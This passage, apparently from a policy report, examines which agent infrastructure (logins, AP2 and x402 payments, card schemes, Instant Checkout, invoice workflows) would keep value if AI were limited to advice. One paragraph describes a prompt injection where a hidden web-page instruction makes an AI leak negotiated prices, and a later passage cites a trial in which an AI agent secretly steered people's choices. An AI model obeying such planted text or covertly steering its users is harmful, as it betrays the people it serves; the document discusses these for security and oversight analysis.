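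Logs also remain useful, but they have to record different things. The supplier's log shows that the manager's account bought twelve boxes, but not that an AI recommended them or that the AI relied on an old delivery record. To investigate a bad purchase, the office would need its own record of what the manager asked, what the AI read, what it recommended and what she did next.

Such records matter more when the advice concerns a loan or a medical treatment. Blycha and colleagues cite a 2024 Canadian case in which a tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. A company can therefore be held responsible for what its AI tells people, even if the AI takes no action. In a dispute over what the AI told a customer, a saved conversation would be better evidence than an agent ID.

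IDs could still help with these records by showing which version of an AI gave the advice. Chan and colleagues suggest that an ID could include a system card, a document describing the AI system. But a version number in the company's log would usually do the same job, and no other company would need to recognize it. If AI only gave advice, the records would therefore keep much more of their value than the shared ID system would.

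Chan and colleagues think IDs could also become part of how companies comply with laws that require them to tell people when they are dealing with an AI. This duty applies to chatbots as well as agents. For a conversation on a company's own website, though, a notice on the screen would be enough.

### Does reading need almost the same system?

A defender of agent infrastructure could reply that an AI reading private records needs nearly everything an agent needs. Here is how the supplier might treat each of them under OAuth:

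| | Purchasing agent | AI that reads prices and recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Application | Registered with the supplier | Registered with the supplier |
| User | Office manager | Office manager |
| Scope | Read prices and place orders | Read prices |
| Expiry | One hour | One hour |
| Supplier's check | Every request | Every request |
| Supplier's log | Prices read and orders placed | Prices read |

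The access itself differs only in the permission to place orders. South's definition of an agent covers both columns because it includes a chat interface that calls tools through MCP. A company following that report would build much of the same system for an advice-only AI in the loose sense.

Security also supports the reply. An attacker could hide an instruction in a supplier's web page that tells the AI to open a web address containing the office's negotiated prices. The AI would only be trying to read a page, but the attacker owns the address and would receive the prices in the request. The office therefore has to limit both which records the AI can see and where it can send requests. Some of Amazon's complaints about Muse also concern reading. Constantin reports that Amazon accuses Muse of scraping account data and showing people products that don't reflect their shopping history. An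 AI that read the account and recommended a product could face the same complaints.

The reply is much weaker as an argument about the value of agent infrastructure. Nearly everything the two columns share comes from OAuth, which websites and phone apps were using before companies built today's agents. These systems would keep their value because they were never specific to agents. An advice-only AI doesn't need most of the parts made for agents, such as IDs that link many smaller agents across different services.

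Similar technology can also support a much smaller business. Suppose a company has 200 employees, each with five agents, and pays a directory provider $2 a month for each agent account. Its monthly bill is

200 × 5 × $2 = $2,000.

If each employee switches to a single advisory assistant with its own account, the bill falls to $400. If the assistant is instead one application that reads data using each employee's existing login, the company might need only one new account, at $2 a month. The supplier would still check a token on every request, but the directory provider would lose between 80% and 99.9% of its revenue from AI accounts.

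A strictly advice-only AI would not need even that one account, because the manager would paste the prices into her question. The company might still want a record of the conversation, since a confidential price list is still confidential after she pastes it.

### Proving that a person acted

A law restricting AI to advice would give identity systems a new problem, which is distinguishing a person's actions from an agent's on the same account. Comet's Assistant works through the customer's computer and Amazon account, so an order in the account history doesn't prove that the customer clicked the button. An office could have an agent place every order through the manager's login and claim that its AI only gave advice.

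Agent IDs wouldn't help much here, because an agent breaking the rule would have no reason to present one. Websites could look for signs of automation, but Chan and colleagues note that CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to tell people from software, are unreliable. They suggest looking for users who work faster than people normally do, but an agent could slow down.

CIBA, the system for approving requests by phone, might be more useful. Before accepting an order, a supplier could use it to send the amount and delivery address to the manager's phone and ask her to confirm with a fingerprint. A company that installed it for its agents' overnight requests could keep using it to check that a person was present. The fingerprint would show that the manager approved the order, but she might not have read it.

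## Payment rails and the test of checkout inside a chatbot

Compared with tool interfaces or logins, payment systems seem to depend more on AI acting rather than only advising. An AI that only recommends printer paper can still search a catalogue, but it doesn't need a mandate to spend $400.

How much of a payment system goes unused depends on whether a person only approves the order or also places it. If the manager approves an order and the AI sends it to the supplier, the AI is still an agent, though a closely supervised one. If she places the order herself on the supplier's website, the AI has only given advice.

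### AP2: signed mandates

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) lets shops and payment companies check that an agent has permission to make a purchase. A Checkout Mandate shows the shop that the agent may buy specific goods, and a Payment Mandate shows the payment companies that it may pay for them.

If the manager is at her desk, the paper order would go roughly as follows, based on AP2's *Flow Examples*:

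1. The agent fills a basket, and the supplier sends back a signed description of the order.
2. The agent passes the order to a "trusted surface", a screen that shows the manager what she is about to buy.
3. She confirms with a fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs both mandates.
4. The agent sends the Payment Mandate to the company that holds her payment details, which returns a token for this purchase.
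5. The agent sends the token and the Checkout Mandate to the supplier, which compares the mandate with the basket and takes the payment.
6. The supplier and its payment processor issue signed receipts.

The trusted surface must run on ordinary code, without a language model, because AP2's designers treat the agent as a possible attacker. Both mandates are tied to a hash of the order, a short code computed from its contents. If someone changed twelve boxes to twenty after the manager signed, the hash would no longer match.

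If she is going to be away, she signs "open" mandates that set limits instead of approving one order. They might allow printer paper from this supplier for under $400 until Friday. They also contain the agent's public key, so no other agent can use them. When the agent has put together an order, it signs the final mandates with its own key, and the supplier checks that the order is within her limits. If the supplier can't tell, it can return an error that brings her back to approve the order herself.

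A limit on each order does not cap total spending. Two $300 orders each fit a $400 limit, but together they cost $600. AP2 therefore forbids an agent from presenting an open mandate again unless the previous attempt was rejected.

Most of these mechanisms are for buyers who are away. If the manager had to approve every order, she would have no use for open mandates or the agent's signing key, though the agent would still carry the mandates she signed. If she ordered on the website, she would hardly need AP2. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* notes that an ordinary e-commerce purchase can often replace the whole procedure when the buyer is present. It also treats existing web security as sufficient when ordinary code handles both ends of the payment. These views come from AP2's designers and are good evidence that mandates have little use without agents.

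The signed mandates and receipts could also be useful in disputes, because together they show what the buyer saw and approved. A company buying a $50,000 machine might want such a record even if an employee had filled the basket, though a confirmation email is enough for twelve boxes of paper.

AP2 adds a layer of authorization to existing payment rails and doesn't move money itself. It works with any payment method, including cards. Suppliers would need software to sign orders and check mandates, but they could leave the checking to their payment processors. Working groups at FIDO, an industry body that develops login standards, continue to standardize AP2.

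### x402: a price in reply to a request

The web's designers reserved status code 402 for "Payment Required" in 1997, but no standard used it for decades. In May 2025 the cryptocurrency company Coinbase published x402, a protocol that uses the code, according to Spark's *x402*.

Suppose an AI needs a supplier's delivery record, and a data company charges one cent to look it up. When the AI's software requests the record, the company's server replies with code 402, the price, the accepted currency and a payment address. The software signs a payment and repeats the request. The server checks the payment, settles it on a blockchain and sends the record. As Cloudflare's *x402* explains, the buyer doesn't need an account with the seller.

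The x402 specification has a similar example, in which a client requests market data that costs one cent, written as 10,000 units of the stablecoin USDC worth a millionth of a dollar each. The signed payment is valid for 65 seconds and contains a single-use number that prevents anyone from collecting it twice. A separate company, called a facilitator, can check the signature, balance and amount for the seller.

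Every step could remain if a person approved the payment. The specification allows any application to be the client, and its list of uses includes people paying for single articles or videos. The difficulty is the cost of the person's time. If the manager takes ten seconds to approve the lookup, and her time costs $40 an hour, her approval costs

10 ÷ 3,600 × $40 ≈ 11 cents,

or eleven times the price of the data. She would do better to set a budget, such as $20 a month, and let ordinary software pay any price below two cents. The specification leaves budgets to the buyer's own software.

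It is debatable whether an AI with such a budget still only advises. The payment moves money, and Stein classifies tools that transfer cryptocurrency as action tools. But the money only buys something to read. A strict regulator might make the office buy a subscription instead, while a more relaxed one might treat the cent as a running cost, like electricity. Under the relaxed rule, x402 would keep the customers who use it to buy data, so there is a better case for its use in advisory work than for a mandate's.

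Unlike AP2, x402 mostly needs new payment rails. Buyers need digital wallets and stablecoins, and sellers need a way to settle on a blockchain. The second version of the specification allows ordinary currencies and bank networks, but all the payment methods it specifies in detail use blockchains.

Spark, which is itself a payments vendor, reports Coinbase's figures for x402 up to April 2026: 165 million transactions worth about $50 million, and 69,000 active agents. The average payment was therefore

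$50 million ÷ 165 million ≈ 30 cents.

A fixed card fee of 30 cents would use up the whole amount, so x402 does seem to serve purchases that cards handle badly. But the total value of x402 payments is still tiny. Shopify, whose software runs online shops, reported $101 billion of sales through its merchants in the first quarter of 2026 alone, according to Marketing Brew's *Shopify is pushing forward with agents and AI* (2026). All x402 payments to date came to about 0.05% of that.

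Coinbase created x402, so it has an interest in a large count. The figures also don't separate data purchases, which an advice-only AI might still make, from other payments, or real customers from developers testing their software. They give a rough idea of how much money could be at risk on this rail today, but little indication of how much of it depends on AI acting.

### Visa and Mastercard: cards for registered agents

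Online shops block a lot of automated traffic to keep out fraudsters, and a customer's shopping agent can look much like a malicious bot. The card networks started with this problem, and Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol and Mastercard's Agent Pay help shops tell the two apart.

The Visa and Mastercard systems both build on the web signatures that some agents already use to identify themselves. Lohe and Allen's *Securing agentic commerce* describes how Cloudflare, which checks traffic for many websites, verifies these signatures. Visa and Mastercard keep directories of registered agents' public keys, and Cloudflare uses them to check that each signature is genuine, unexpired and not a copy of an earlier one. Each request also has a tag that shows whether the agent is browsing or paying.

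A payment token is a substitute for a card number, and phones already use one for contactless payments. Mastercard (2025) extended this system with Agentic Tokens, which let customers decide what an agent may buy and let shops and banks see that an agent made the purchase.

If the manager paid on the supplier's website, the paying tag and the agent's token would go unused. The browsing tag would still help an AI that compares prices, because suppliers might otherwise block it as a bot. The browsing tag could also help enforce an advice-only rule, since a shop could let registered agents browse but refuse their requests to pay. This would only work on agents whose developers chose to register them.

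These schemes extend existing payment rails. According to Lohe and Allen, Visa and Mastercard designed them so that merchants wouldn't have to change their infrastructure. A merchant mainly has to check the agent's signature, as Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* describes, and Cloudflare can do that for the merchant. The networks also keep their business when no agent is involved, because if the manager types in her Mastercard number herself, Mastercard still processes the payment.

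Visa's *From bot to buyer* argues that merchants must be able to trust and understand agents, "or agentic commerce will not happen". If so, agents and the schemes that make this possible would depend equally on each other. However, Comet and Muse have both shopped on Amazon without Amazon's trust.

| Design | What remains if the manager approves and the AI sends the order | What remains if she orders on the website | Rails |
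|---|---|---|---|
| AP2 | Mandates she signs for each order | Very little | Any payment method, including cards |
| x402 | Every step, but approval can cost more than the purchase | Payments for data, if the rules allow them | Mostly new |
| Visa and Mastercard | Nearly everything | Signed browsing | Existing card networks with an added layer |

### Instant Checkout

In September 2025, OpenAI launched Instant Checkout, which let Americans buy from Etsy sellers without leaving ChatGPT, and said that more than a million Shopify merchants would follow. Instant Checkout ran on the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP), an open standard that OpenAI developed with the payments company Stripe.

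OpenAI's *Buy it in ChatGPT* (2025) describes how a purchase worked. ChatGPT showed products in reply to a shopping question. The user tapped "Buy" and confirmed the order, address and payment details, which ChatGPT sent to the merchant. If the merchant accepted the order, it charged the card through its usual processor and shipped the goods. The payment token worked only for that merchant and amount. Users could buy only one item at a time, and merchants paid a small fee on each completed purchase.

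This required merchants to add little to their existing systems. Those using Stripe could enable payments from agents with as little as one line of code.

Instant Checkout was also barely agentic. The market research firm Forrester makes this point in *What It Means That The Leader In “Agentic Commerce” Just Pulled Back*, noting that agentic processes should involve more autonomy. The shopper chose the product and approved the payment, and ChatGPT passed the order on. OpenAI therefore tested whether people would rather pay in a chat than on a shop's website, not whether they wanted AI to shop for them while they did something else.

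OpenAI removed the feature on March 4, 2026, according to Forrester's *Power Couple OpenAI + Amazon May Have Just Won Consumer Agentic Commerce* (2026). The Information, which broke the news, said the reasons were unclear. Its source, a person familiar with the project, said OpenAI's staff had realized that users were researching products in ChatGPT but not buying them there.

OpenAI explained on March 24, in *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT* (2026), that the first version of Instant Checkout had not offered "the level of flexibility that we aspire to provide", so merchants would use their own checkouts while OpenAI concentrated on product discovery. Modern Retail's *Digital Marketing Redux* (2026) reported that several people involved in the program had told reporters that it didn't drive sales and that merchants had decided to handle the transaction themselves. These accounts are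 compatible, because a merchant that makes few sales through a chatbot has little reason to give up control of its checkout.

### A dozen merchants or thirty

Few Shopify merchants ever took part, but published counts differ. Shopify's president, Harley Finkelstein, said on March 3 that about a dozen were selling through AI tools. About a month earlier, Shopify had told Forrester that the number was "closer to 30 and climbing".

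Growth can't explain the difference, because the smaller number is the later one. The range of chatbots can't explain it either. Retail Systems' *OpenAI to pivot from ‘Instant Checkout’ ChatGPT feature months after launch* reports that Finkelstein's dozen covered Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot as well as ChatGPT, which should have made his number larger. Shopify may have counted merchants with the connection switched on in one case and merchants making sales in the other, but this is a guess.

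The choice between the two numbers matters little, because even 30 merchants would be only 0.003% of the million that OpenAI had promised. Both numbers leave out Etsy's sellers, who could use Instant Checkout from its first day.

Finkelstein blamed the low numbers on limited access from the AI applications, Marketing Brew reported. If he was right, many users who researched a product in ChatGPT couldn't buy it there, so the low numbers would be weak evidence that they didn't want to.

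### Why shoppers may not have bought

Walmart offers a closer comparison because it sold through both routes. Daniel Danker, a Walmart executive, said that the share of shoppers who ended up buying (the conversion rate) was three times lower with checkout inside ChatGPT than when shoppers were sent to Walmart's website, according to Axios' *Retailers split on AI checkout options amid mixed results* (2026).

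Suppose 3% of the shoppers sent to Walmart's website buy something, and each buyer spends $50. Out of 1,000 shoppers, 30 buy, and Walmart takes in $1,500. Inside ChatGPT, only ten would buy, spending $500 in total, and Walmart would owe OpenAI a fee on those sales. A shop facing these figures would want its own checkout back even if it had no objection to AI agents.

Both routes had the same retailer and starting point, but the shoppers and products may have differed. Walmart also has an interest in keeping customers on its own site. A person placed the order on both routes, so a difference between human and AI buyers can't explain the gap.

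Forrester describes faults in the service that could have put people off. Chatbots often took product information from shops' websites and had no data on the stock planned for this new channel, so they showed items that had sold out or that the shop had never meant to sell there. Forrester also argues that completing an order is an emotional step where shops can easily lose a customer's trust or patience.

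In Forrester's March 2026 survey of regular chatbot users in the United States, Britain and Canada, the most common uses were asking general questions and researching products, and the least common was buying inside the chatbot. Shoppers may want advice more than a checkout, but few shops offer checkout inside a chatbot, which could also explain the low use.

Instant Checkout had too few merchants, an unfinished product and perhaps reluctant shoppers. If it was withdrawn mainly because shoppers were reluctant, an advice-only rule would sacrifice little by preventing chatbot checkouts. If the main causes were the other two, a better version might attract demand, and the rule would sacrifice more. We can't tell from the withdrawal which explanation is right. But product research in a chatbot can continue without a checkout, since ChatGPT's users kept doing it after the withdrawal.

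### Turning the protocol toward discovery

OpenAI kept ACP, which had carried orders and payment details from ChatGPT to merchants. From March 2026, merchants also used it to send product feeds and promotions to ChatGPT, so that the chatbot could compare products using current information. Target, Best Buy, The Home Depot and other large retailers connected their catalogues. Merchants on Shopify did not need to do anything, because Shopify already supplied their product data.

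The change reversed Shopify's original promise of sales in ChatGPT with "no links or redirects". Shoppers now find a product in ChatGPT and pay on the merchant's own site, in a browser inside the app or a separate tab, Shopify told Digital Commerce 360 (2026).

ChatGPT's part in this is to read a catalogue and make a recommendation, which an advice-only AI in the loose sense could also do. The product feeds therefore keep their value even if AI doesn't act, and some evidence suggests that good ones make money. Finkelstein said that visits to Shopify stores from AI sources grew eightfold in a year, and that visitors bought twice as often when the AI had searched Shopify's catalogue as when it had relied on information scraped from the web. He was speaking to investors, and merchants with good catalogue data may have better shops in other ways. But these sales began with an AI's advice, and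 accurate data is a plausible reason for the higher rate.

The parts of ACP that send an order and a payment token have no role in discovery. OpenAI also lost the fee it had charged on completed purchases, and Retail Systems noted that it was unclear whether the company would take a share of sales made through apps. How much could be salvaged therefore depended on the owner. Merchants could use their catalogue data for discovery at little cost, while OpenAI had to give up a source of income or find another way to charge.

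Some purchases stayed inside chatbots. Walmart introduced an app within ChatGPT with its own payments, loyalty scheme and customer accounts. Instacart, Target and Expedia had also built apps that people could buy through. Gap let people buy its clothes directly in Gemini through Google's commerce protocol. So in its retreat, OpenAI partly went back to giving advice and partly handed the checkout to the merchants.

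### OpenAI tries again

On November 13, 2026, OpenAI returned to purchases with ChatGPT Wallet, built with American Express, Mastercard and Visa. It launched first for Pro subscribers in the United States, who can use it through OpenAI's AI agents, called "dots". Chaya Nayak, who leads OpenAI's payments work, called it "the next step" after product discovery, according to Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (2026).

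ChatGPT Wallet lets a user add a card once and approve each purchase without entering the details again, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Introduces ChatGPT Wallet to Let AI Agents Make Purchases* (2026). Every purchase requires a security check, and the agent never sees the card number. The card's usual rewards and its protections in eligible disputes still apply.

The new design avoids one of Instant Checkout's main weaknesses. Merchants had to connect to Instant Checkout before they could sell through it, whereas businesses can accept the wallet with their existing systems, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026). They still have to make sure their websites don't block agents by mistake and their fraud checks recognize legitimate purchases. Visa and Mastercard designed their schemes to solve this problem.

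The launch is evidence that OpenAI and three card networks expect people to want agents that pay, so the withdrawal in March should not be taken as final proof that people don't. After three weeks with one group of subscribers, it is too early to tell whether shoppers want them.

The wallet could allow a much cleaner test than Instant Checkout did. OpenAI could recommend the same product to similar users, let the agent complete the purchase for half of them, and send the other half to the shop's website. Both groups would see the same shop, price and stock, so a difference in sales would come from whether the agent or the user completed the order. If the two groups bought about equally often, the wallet would be a convenience that shops could lose without much harm.

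Users already approve every purchase, so a law requiring human approval would barely affect the wallet. A law barring AI from sending orders would end it, and shoppers would click through to the shop instead, as Shopify shoppers in ChatGPT began doing in March. Most would still pay with the same cards.

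## Workflows redesigned for delegated work

When an agent enters and pays invoices, staff handle only the ones it can't finish, and managers plan staffing around those exceptions. Because the agent works through the night, the company can promise suppliers a faster answer. These changes don't appear on a balance sheet, but they can cost more than the software. *The Enterprise AI Playbook* (Pereira, Graylin and Brynjolfsson, 2026) cites earlier research which found that companies spend up to $10 on process redesign, retraining and similar changes for every $1 on technology.

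### A thousand invoices a day

Suppose a company receives 1,000 invoices a day. Its agent reads each one, matches it to an order and enters it in the accounts. The agent finishes 950 and passes 50 to staff, who spend four minutes on each:

50 × 4 ÷ 60 ≈ 3.3 hours.

An advice-only AI in the loose sense could still read the invoices and suggest the entries, but a person would have to check and enter them. At 1.5 minutes each, that takes

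1,000 × 1.5 ÷ 60 = 25 hours.

If staff work seven hours a day, handling the agent's exceptions takes half of one person's day, while the advice-only arrangement needs nearly four people.

The company would also find it harder to meet its deadlines. Four people can enter 1,120 invoices a day. If 1,300 arrive on a Monday, 180 are left over, and because the staff can handle only 120 extra a day, they don't catch up until Wednesday. The agent would have passed 65 exceptions to staff, and one person could have cleared them in under four and a half hours. A company that had promised every supplier an answer within a day would have to hire more people or drop the promise.

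The switch itself could be a bigger problem. If the company had kept only one clerk, who could enter 280 invoices a day, the backlog would grow by 720 a day until new staff arrived. She might also have lost some of her skill at routine entries.

The loss is smaller for a company that already has someone approve every entry. Suppose that checking takes one of the 1.5 minutes and typing takes the rest:

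| Arrangement | What staff do | Staff time per day |
|---|---|---|
| Agent, with review of exceptions | Resolve 50 invoices | 3.3 hours |
| Agent, with approval of every entry | Check 1,000 entries | 16.7 hours |
| Advice-only AI | Check and type 1,000 entries | 25 hours |

Switching to advice-only AI adds 21.7 hours a day for the first company but only 8.3 for the second.

Staff would need the full 25 hours only if they entered invoices one at a time. An advice-only AI could put the 950 routine entries into a single file, which a clerk could load into the accounting system in a few minutes. A person would still have made the change, and the company would need hardly any extra staff. But the clerk would have checked almost nothing, so a law meant to keep people in charge might require her to look at each entry. Checking takes two-thirds of the 25 hours, and the company could skip it if the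 law allowed that and the company thought it safe.

### What a real invoice department would keep

Pereira and colleagues describe an American logistics company that receives more than 100,000 repair invoices a year for its refrigerated trailers. The invoices arrive by email, fax and phone. Seven people used to match them to templates and type them into the company's systems. Now AI enters the data directly, and two people do the remaining work.

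Before the AI could work, the company had to clear out its invoice templates. It had 750 by one executive's count, most of them repetitive. Staff also reviewed thousands of the AI's outputs and explained every mistake.

This preparation would keep most of its value if AI only advised. An AI needs clean templates to suggest an entry as much as to make one. Written rules, such as one requiring a manager's approval for repairs above a certain price, would be just as useful. So would categories of exception, which let a clerk confirm ordinary invoices quickly and send an invoice with no order number to the purchasing department.

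Companies could keep their methods for deciding what needs review if their AI only gave advice. *READY or Not* (2026) looks for the cheapest oversight policy that meets a reliability target. In its example, the system accepts some clinical audits automatically and a clinician reviews the rest. With advice-only AI, the same method could identify which suggestions staff should study closely.

The staffing plan is harder to keep, though the logistics company might lose less than the invented one. At 250 working days a year, it receives about 400 invoices a day. The AI's reported accuracy is 85%. If that means that 15% of invoices need a person, the two remaining staff have 60 a day to resolve, or about 14 minutes for each. With advice-only AI, someone would also have to enter the other 340:

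340 × 1.5 ÷ 60 = 8.5 hours.

That is a little over one extra person, so the company would need about three people instead of seven. It would keep roughly three-quarters of the labor it saved, because most of the saving came from reading and matching invoices, which an advice-only AI can also do. The invented company does worse because its exceptions are few and quick to resolve, so nearly all of its work is routine entry.

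A company may also still employ people who know the old job. The logistics company's president talked about moving staff to the next bottleneck. Headcount reduction was the main outcome in 45% of the deployments that Pereira and colleagues studied. In the rest, companies moved people to other work, avoided hiring or made no reduction.

### People in the loop in 2025

How much companies would lose depends on how far they have already removed people from the work. Pereira and colleagues studied 51 deployments at 41 organizations, mostly through interviews between August 2025 and February 2026. In 46% of the deployments, people worked alongside the AI or approved each output. In another 34%, the AI did more than 80% of the work and people reviewed exceptions or final outputs. Only 20% were agentic, meaning that the AI completed multi-step tasks without human intervention.

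The companies that reviewed only exceptions reported a median productivity gain of 71%, compared with 30% for those that approved everything. Pereira and colleagues acknowledge that some of this gap comes from the type of work, because companies tend to use exception review for high-volume tasks where they can correct mistakes. The study also included only successful projects and relied mainly on the companies' own figures, so ordinary results are probably worse.

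For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed 306 people who build agents, between July and October 2025, and interviewed 20 teams. Of the 60 people who answered the question about a system in use or in a pilot, about 41 (68%) said their agent takes at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and about 28 (47%) said it takes fewer than five.

Of the 20 teams interviewed, 16 had set the order of their system's work in advance. An agent that prepares requests for insurance approval, for example, always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks.

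Some of these systems would barely change under an advice-only rule. One agent recommends how to fix a fault in a company's computer systems, and engineers carry out the fix. Another has read-only access to such systems and writes bug reports for engineers to review. Their developers call them agents, but both are close to advice-only AI in the loose sense.

The limit of ten steps is less reassuring, because a person who reviews an agent's work after ten steps may approve all of it at once. If three of those steps changed something, she would have to make those three changes herself when working with an advice-only AI. Frequent human review therefore doesn't guarantee that switching back to an advice-only AI would take little extra work.

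*Making Sense of AI Agents Hype* (Su, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 138 conference talks by practitioners from September 2024 to September 2025. AI models extracted the main points from the transcripts, and other models and people checked the results. Teams increasingly started with simple tasks and expanded the agents' autonomy in stages. Fixed workflows suited predictable work, while highly autonomous agents often required a substantial redesign.

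A company that rebuilt a whole process around autonomous agents has more to undo than one that added an agent to a single step of an existing process, because the second company can give that step back to a person. Su and colleagues found that coordination is simpler in systems that treat people, tools and AI models as the same kind of participant. If a company with such a system has someone to do the work, replacing an agent with that person might take little more than a change of settings.

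### Rising autonomy in 2026

These studies mostly describe 2025, and people have since given agents more freedom. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) covers 998,481 tool calls by its customers' systems. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of them. This is an upper bound, because the AI that classified the calls sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. Involvement also requires much less than approving each action. Involvement was less common on complex tasks (67%) than on the simplest ones (87%).

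Only 0.8% of the actions, such as sending an email to a customer, seemed irreversible. That helps explain why companies are willing to review work afterwards, as the office in the paper errand did on Fridays.

Anthropic tracked whole sessions in Claude Code, its coding agent, and found that new users let it run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They had moved from approving each action to watching for problems, much as the invoice clerks do. The default settings require approval, so part of the change may just be users adjusting the settings to their preferences.

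Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. The median turn in Claude Code still lasted only about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October and January.

Surveys from later in 2026 cover more ordinary companies, and they give a mixed picture:

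- In June, Stack Overflow published answers from 1,100 developers and other technology workers. Agent use had risen sharply, but most organizations still limited agents' autonomy, as Salivio (2026), in *Workplace AI agent use rises, but oversight stays key*, reports.
- IBM and Oxford Economics surveyed 1,667 executives between April and June. Agents acted across workflows at 48% of their organizations, according to EconoTimes' *IBM Survey Finds Few AI Executives Control Investment Decisions* (2026), but 75% reported that governance, risk or compliance had delayed AI-driven action.
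- In VentureBeat's August survey, 56% of respondents whose organizations use autonomous agents said they let some changes to live systems go ahead without human review, or planned to within a year. The July figure was 75%, according to Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*.
- In November, over half of 3,600 decision-makers said their AI could act on its own, as Pogorelec (2026), in *87% say their AI controls need to work better*, reports.
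- In December, 41% of 1,754 senior leaders said their organizations let agents make or approve material business decisions, according to EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (2026). Only 6% could monitor most or all of their agents, detect problems and recover from them.

These surveys measure what companies allow, which can differ greatly from how much work agents finish alone. A company with one agent that approves small refunds may give the same answer as an insurer that has handed over its whole claims department. The fall from 75% to 56% in one month may also partly reflect a change in who answered. The surveys are good evidence that many companies now let agents act without approval, but they don't show how many jobs depend on it.

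There is also little evidence about how carefully people review. Most research on oversight is either conceptual or uses artificial checking tasks, according to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026). *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) cites a trial in which, 86% of the time, people chose the option their AI agent had secretly been assigned to favor. If a clerk approves nearly everything she sees, her company gets little protection from the 16.7 hours of checking it pays for. Asking her to type the entries as well would raise the cost without making her more careful.

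### Which work could go back to advice cheaply

Limiting an AI to advice again makes the least difference where a person must approve each result anyway. In the American healthcare systems that Pereira and colleagues describe, AI drafts notes from a conversation between doctor and patient, and the doctor must review every note before it enters the medical record. Even with this review, the average gain in clinical documentation was 66%. If the AI could no longer send the approved note to the record, the doctor would have to save it herself, which takes a few seconds. Legal documents and large advertising campaigns are similar, because one error can cost more than the time spent on review.

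Sorting is another good candidate, even at high volume. One technology company had six analysts handling about 1,500 security alerts a month, most of them false alarms. After AI took over the first round of sorting, the company covered 40,000 alerts a month with the equivalent of 1.5 analysts. An advice-only AI could rank the same alerts and leave the analysts to investigate the top-ranked ones. Since nobody needs to respond to a false alarm, the company would keep most of the savings, as long as it didn't require a person to close each one.

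Customer service is much harder to hand back to people. A food delivery company told Pereira and colleagues that an agent fully handles 90–95% of complaints about problems such as missing orders. Each justified complaint needs a response, often a refund. If such a company had 10,000 complaints a day, spending one minute on each would take 167 hours, a day's work for about 24 people. Customers used to an instant refund would also have to wait for an employee.

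Ordering stock falls in between. A supermarket chain with about 25 stores replaced its human buyer with an AI system and reported 40% less waste and 80% fewer empty shelves. Pereira and colleagues classify the system as fully autonomous, but the project lead described it both as buying and as "telling them what to buy". The chain could keep much of the benefit with advice-only AI if a manager can approve a day's orders as one list, but not if she must consider thousands of products separately for each store, which she couldn't do.

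The companies that build the most advanced AI would have the most to undo if their AI could only advise. In November 2026, Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research, a safety organization, collected figures these companies had published. Claude writes more than 90% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, and in August it led 26% of the company's AI research and development work, up from less than 1% in February. At OpenAI's research organization, agents do 5.7 days of work for every day a person works.

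People at these companies still set the broad direction and make the most important decisions, but they see very little of what the agents do. Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 records of agent activity a week, and people read about 50 of them.

Even so, Claude sessions at Anthropic spend about 80% of their time waiting for a person. Without the waiting, the same work would take a fifth of the time, which gives the company a strong reason to remove more human steps. An advice-only rule would add human steps, because a person would have to make every change that Claude now makes between waits.

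## Whether stranded assets would keep advice-only AI out

A manager who keeps an ordering agent only because it cost $50,000 to set up is committing the sunk-cost fallacy. That money is gone whether she keeps the agent or not, so she should compare what each option will earn and cost in the future. But past spending can favor agents even without this fallacy, because it changes those future costs.

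### One company over five years

Suppose agents would earn a company $100,000 a year, while advice-only AI would earn it $70,000 with staff carrying out its recommendations. Of the $80,000 the company spends on assets for agents, $32,000 goes to things advice-only AI would also need, such as clean product data and read permissions, and $48,000 goes to things only agents use. Once the company has built for agents, switching to advice-only AI costs $20,000, mostly for retraining.

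| | Agents | Advice-only AI | Agents' lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the company builds anything | 500 − 80 = 420 | 350 − 32 = 318 | 102 |
| After it has built for agents | 500 | 350 − 20 = 330 | 170 |

The agents' lead grows by 68. Of this, 48 is because the company no longer has to pay for the agent-only assets, and 20 is the switching cost. But most of the lead comes from execution. Agents earn 30 more each year, or 150 over five years, so they would still be well ahead if switching were free.

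The company might prefer advice-only AI anyway if agents did enough harm, for instance by paying fraudulent invoices. Dividing the lead by five gives the expected yearly harm at which the company is indifferent:

before building: 102 ÷ 5 = 20.4

after building: 170 ÷ 5 = 34

If agents have a 10% chance each year of causing a loss of 250, the expected harm is 25 a year. A company starting from nothing would then be right to choose advice-only AI, while one that had already built infrastructure for agents would be right to keep using them. Both would use agents if the expected harm were 10, and neither would if it were 50. Past spending changes the decision only when the expected harm is between 20.4 and 34.

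Even then, it may only delay the switch. If the company has to replace all its agent assets after five years, agents are worth 420 again, and advice-only AI is worth 350 − 32 − 20 = 298. The lead falls to 122, and the company is indifferent at a harm of 24.4 a year. With a harm of 28 a year, it would keep its agents for now and switch when they wore out. But real companies replace systems piece by piece, so the whole choice may never reopen at once.

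A company also counts only the harm it pays for. If agents caused harm worth 50 a year but 40 of it fell on other people, the company would count only 10 and choose agents even before it had built any infrastructure for them. Making the company liable for the other 40 would then do far more to move it toward advice-only AI than lowering its switching cost would.

### Skills and the cost of going back

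Heydari (2026), in *Adaptive Complementarity in Human–AI Systems*, gives a general rule for when to change how people and AI divide their work. A company should switch if

Δ + γL > κ.

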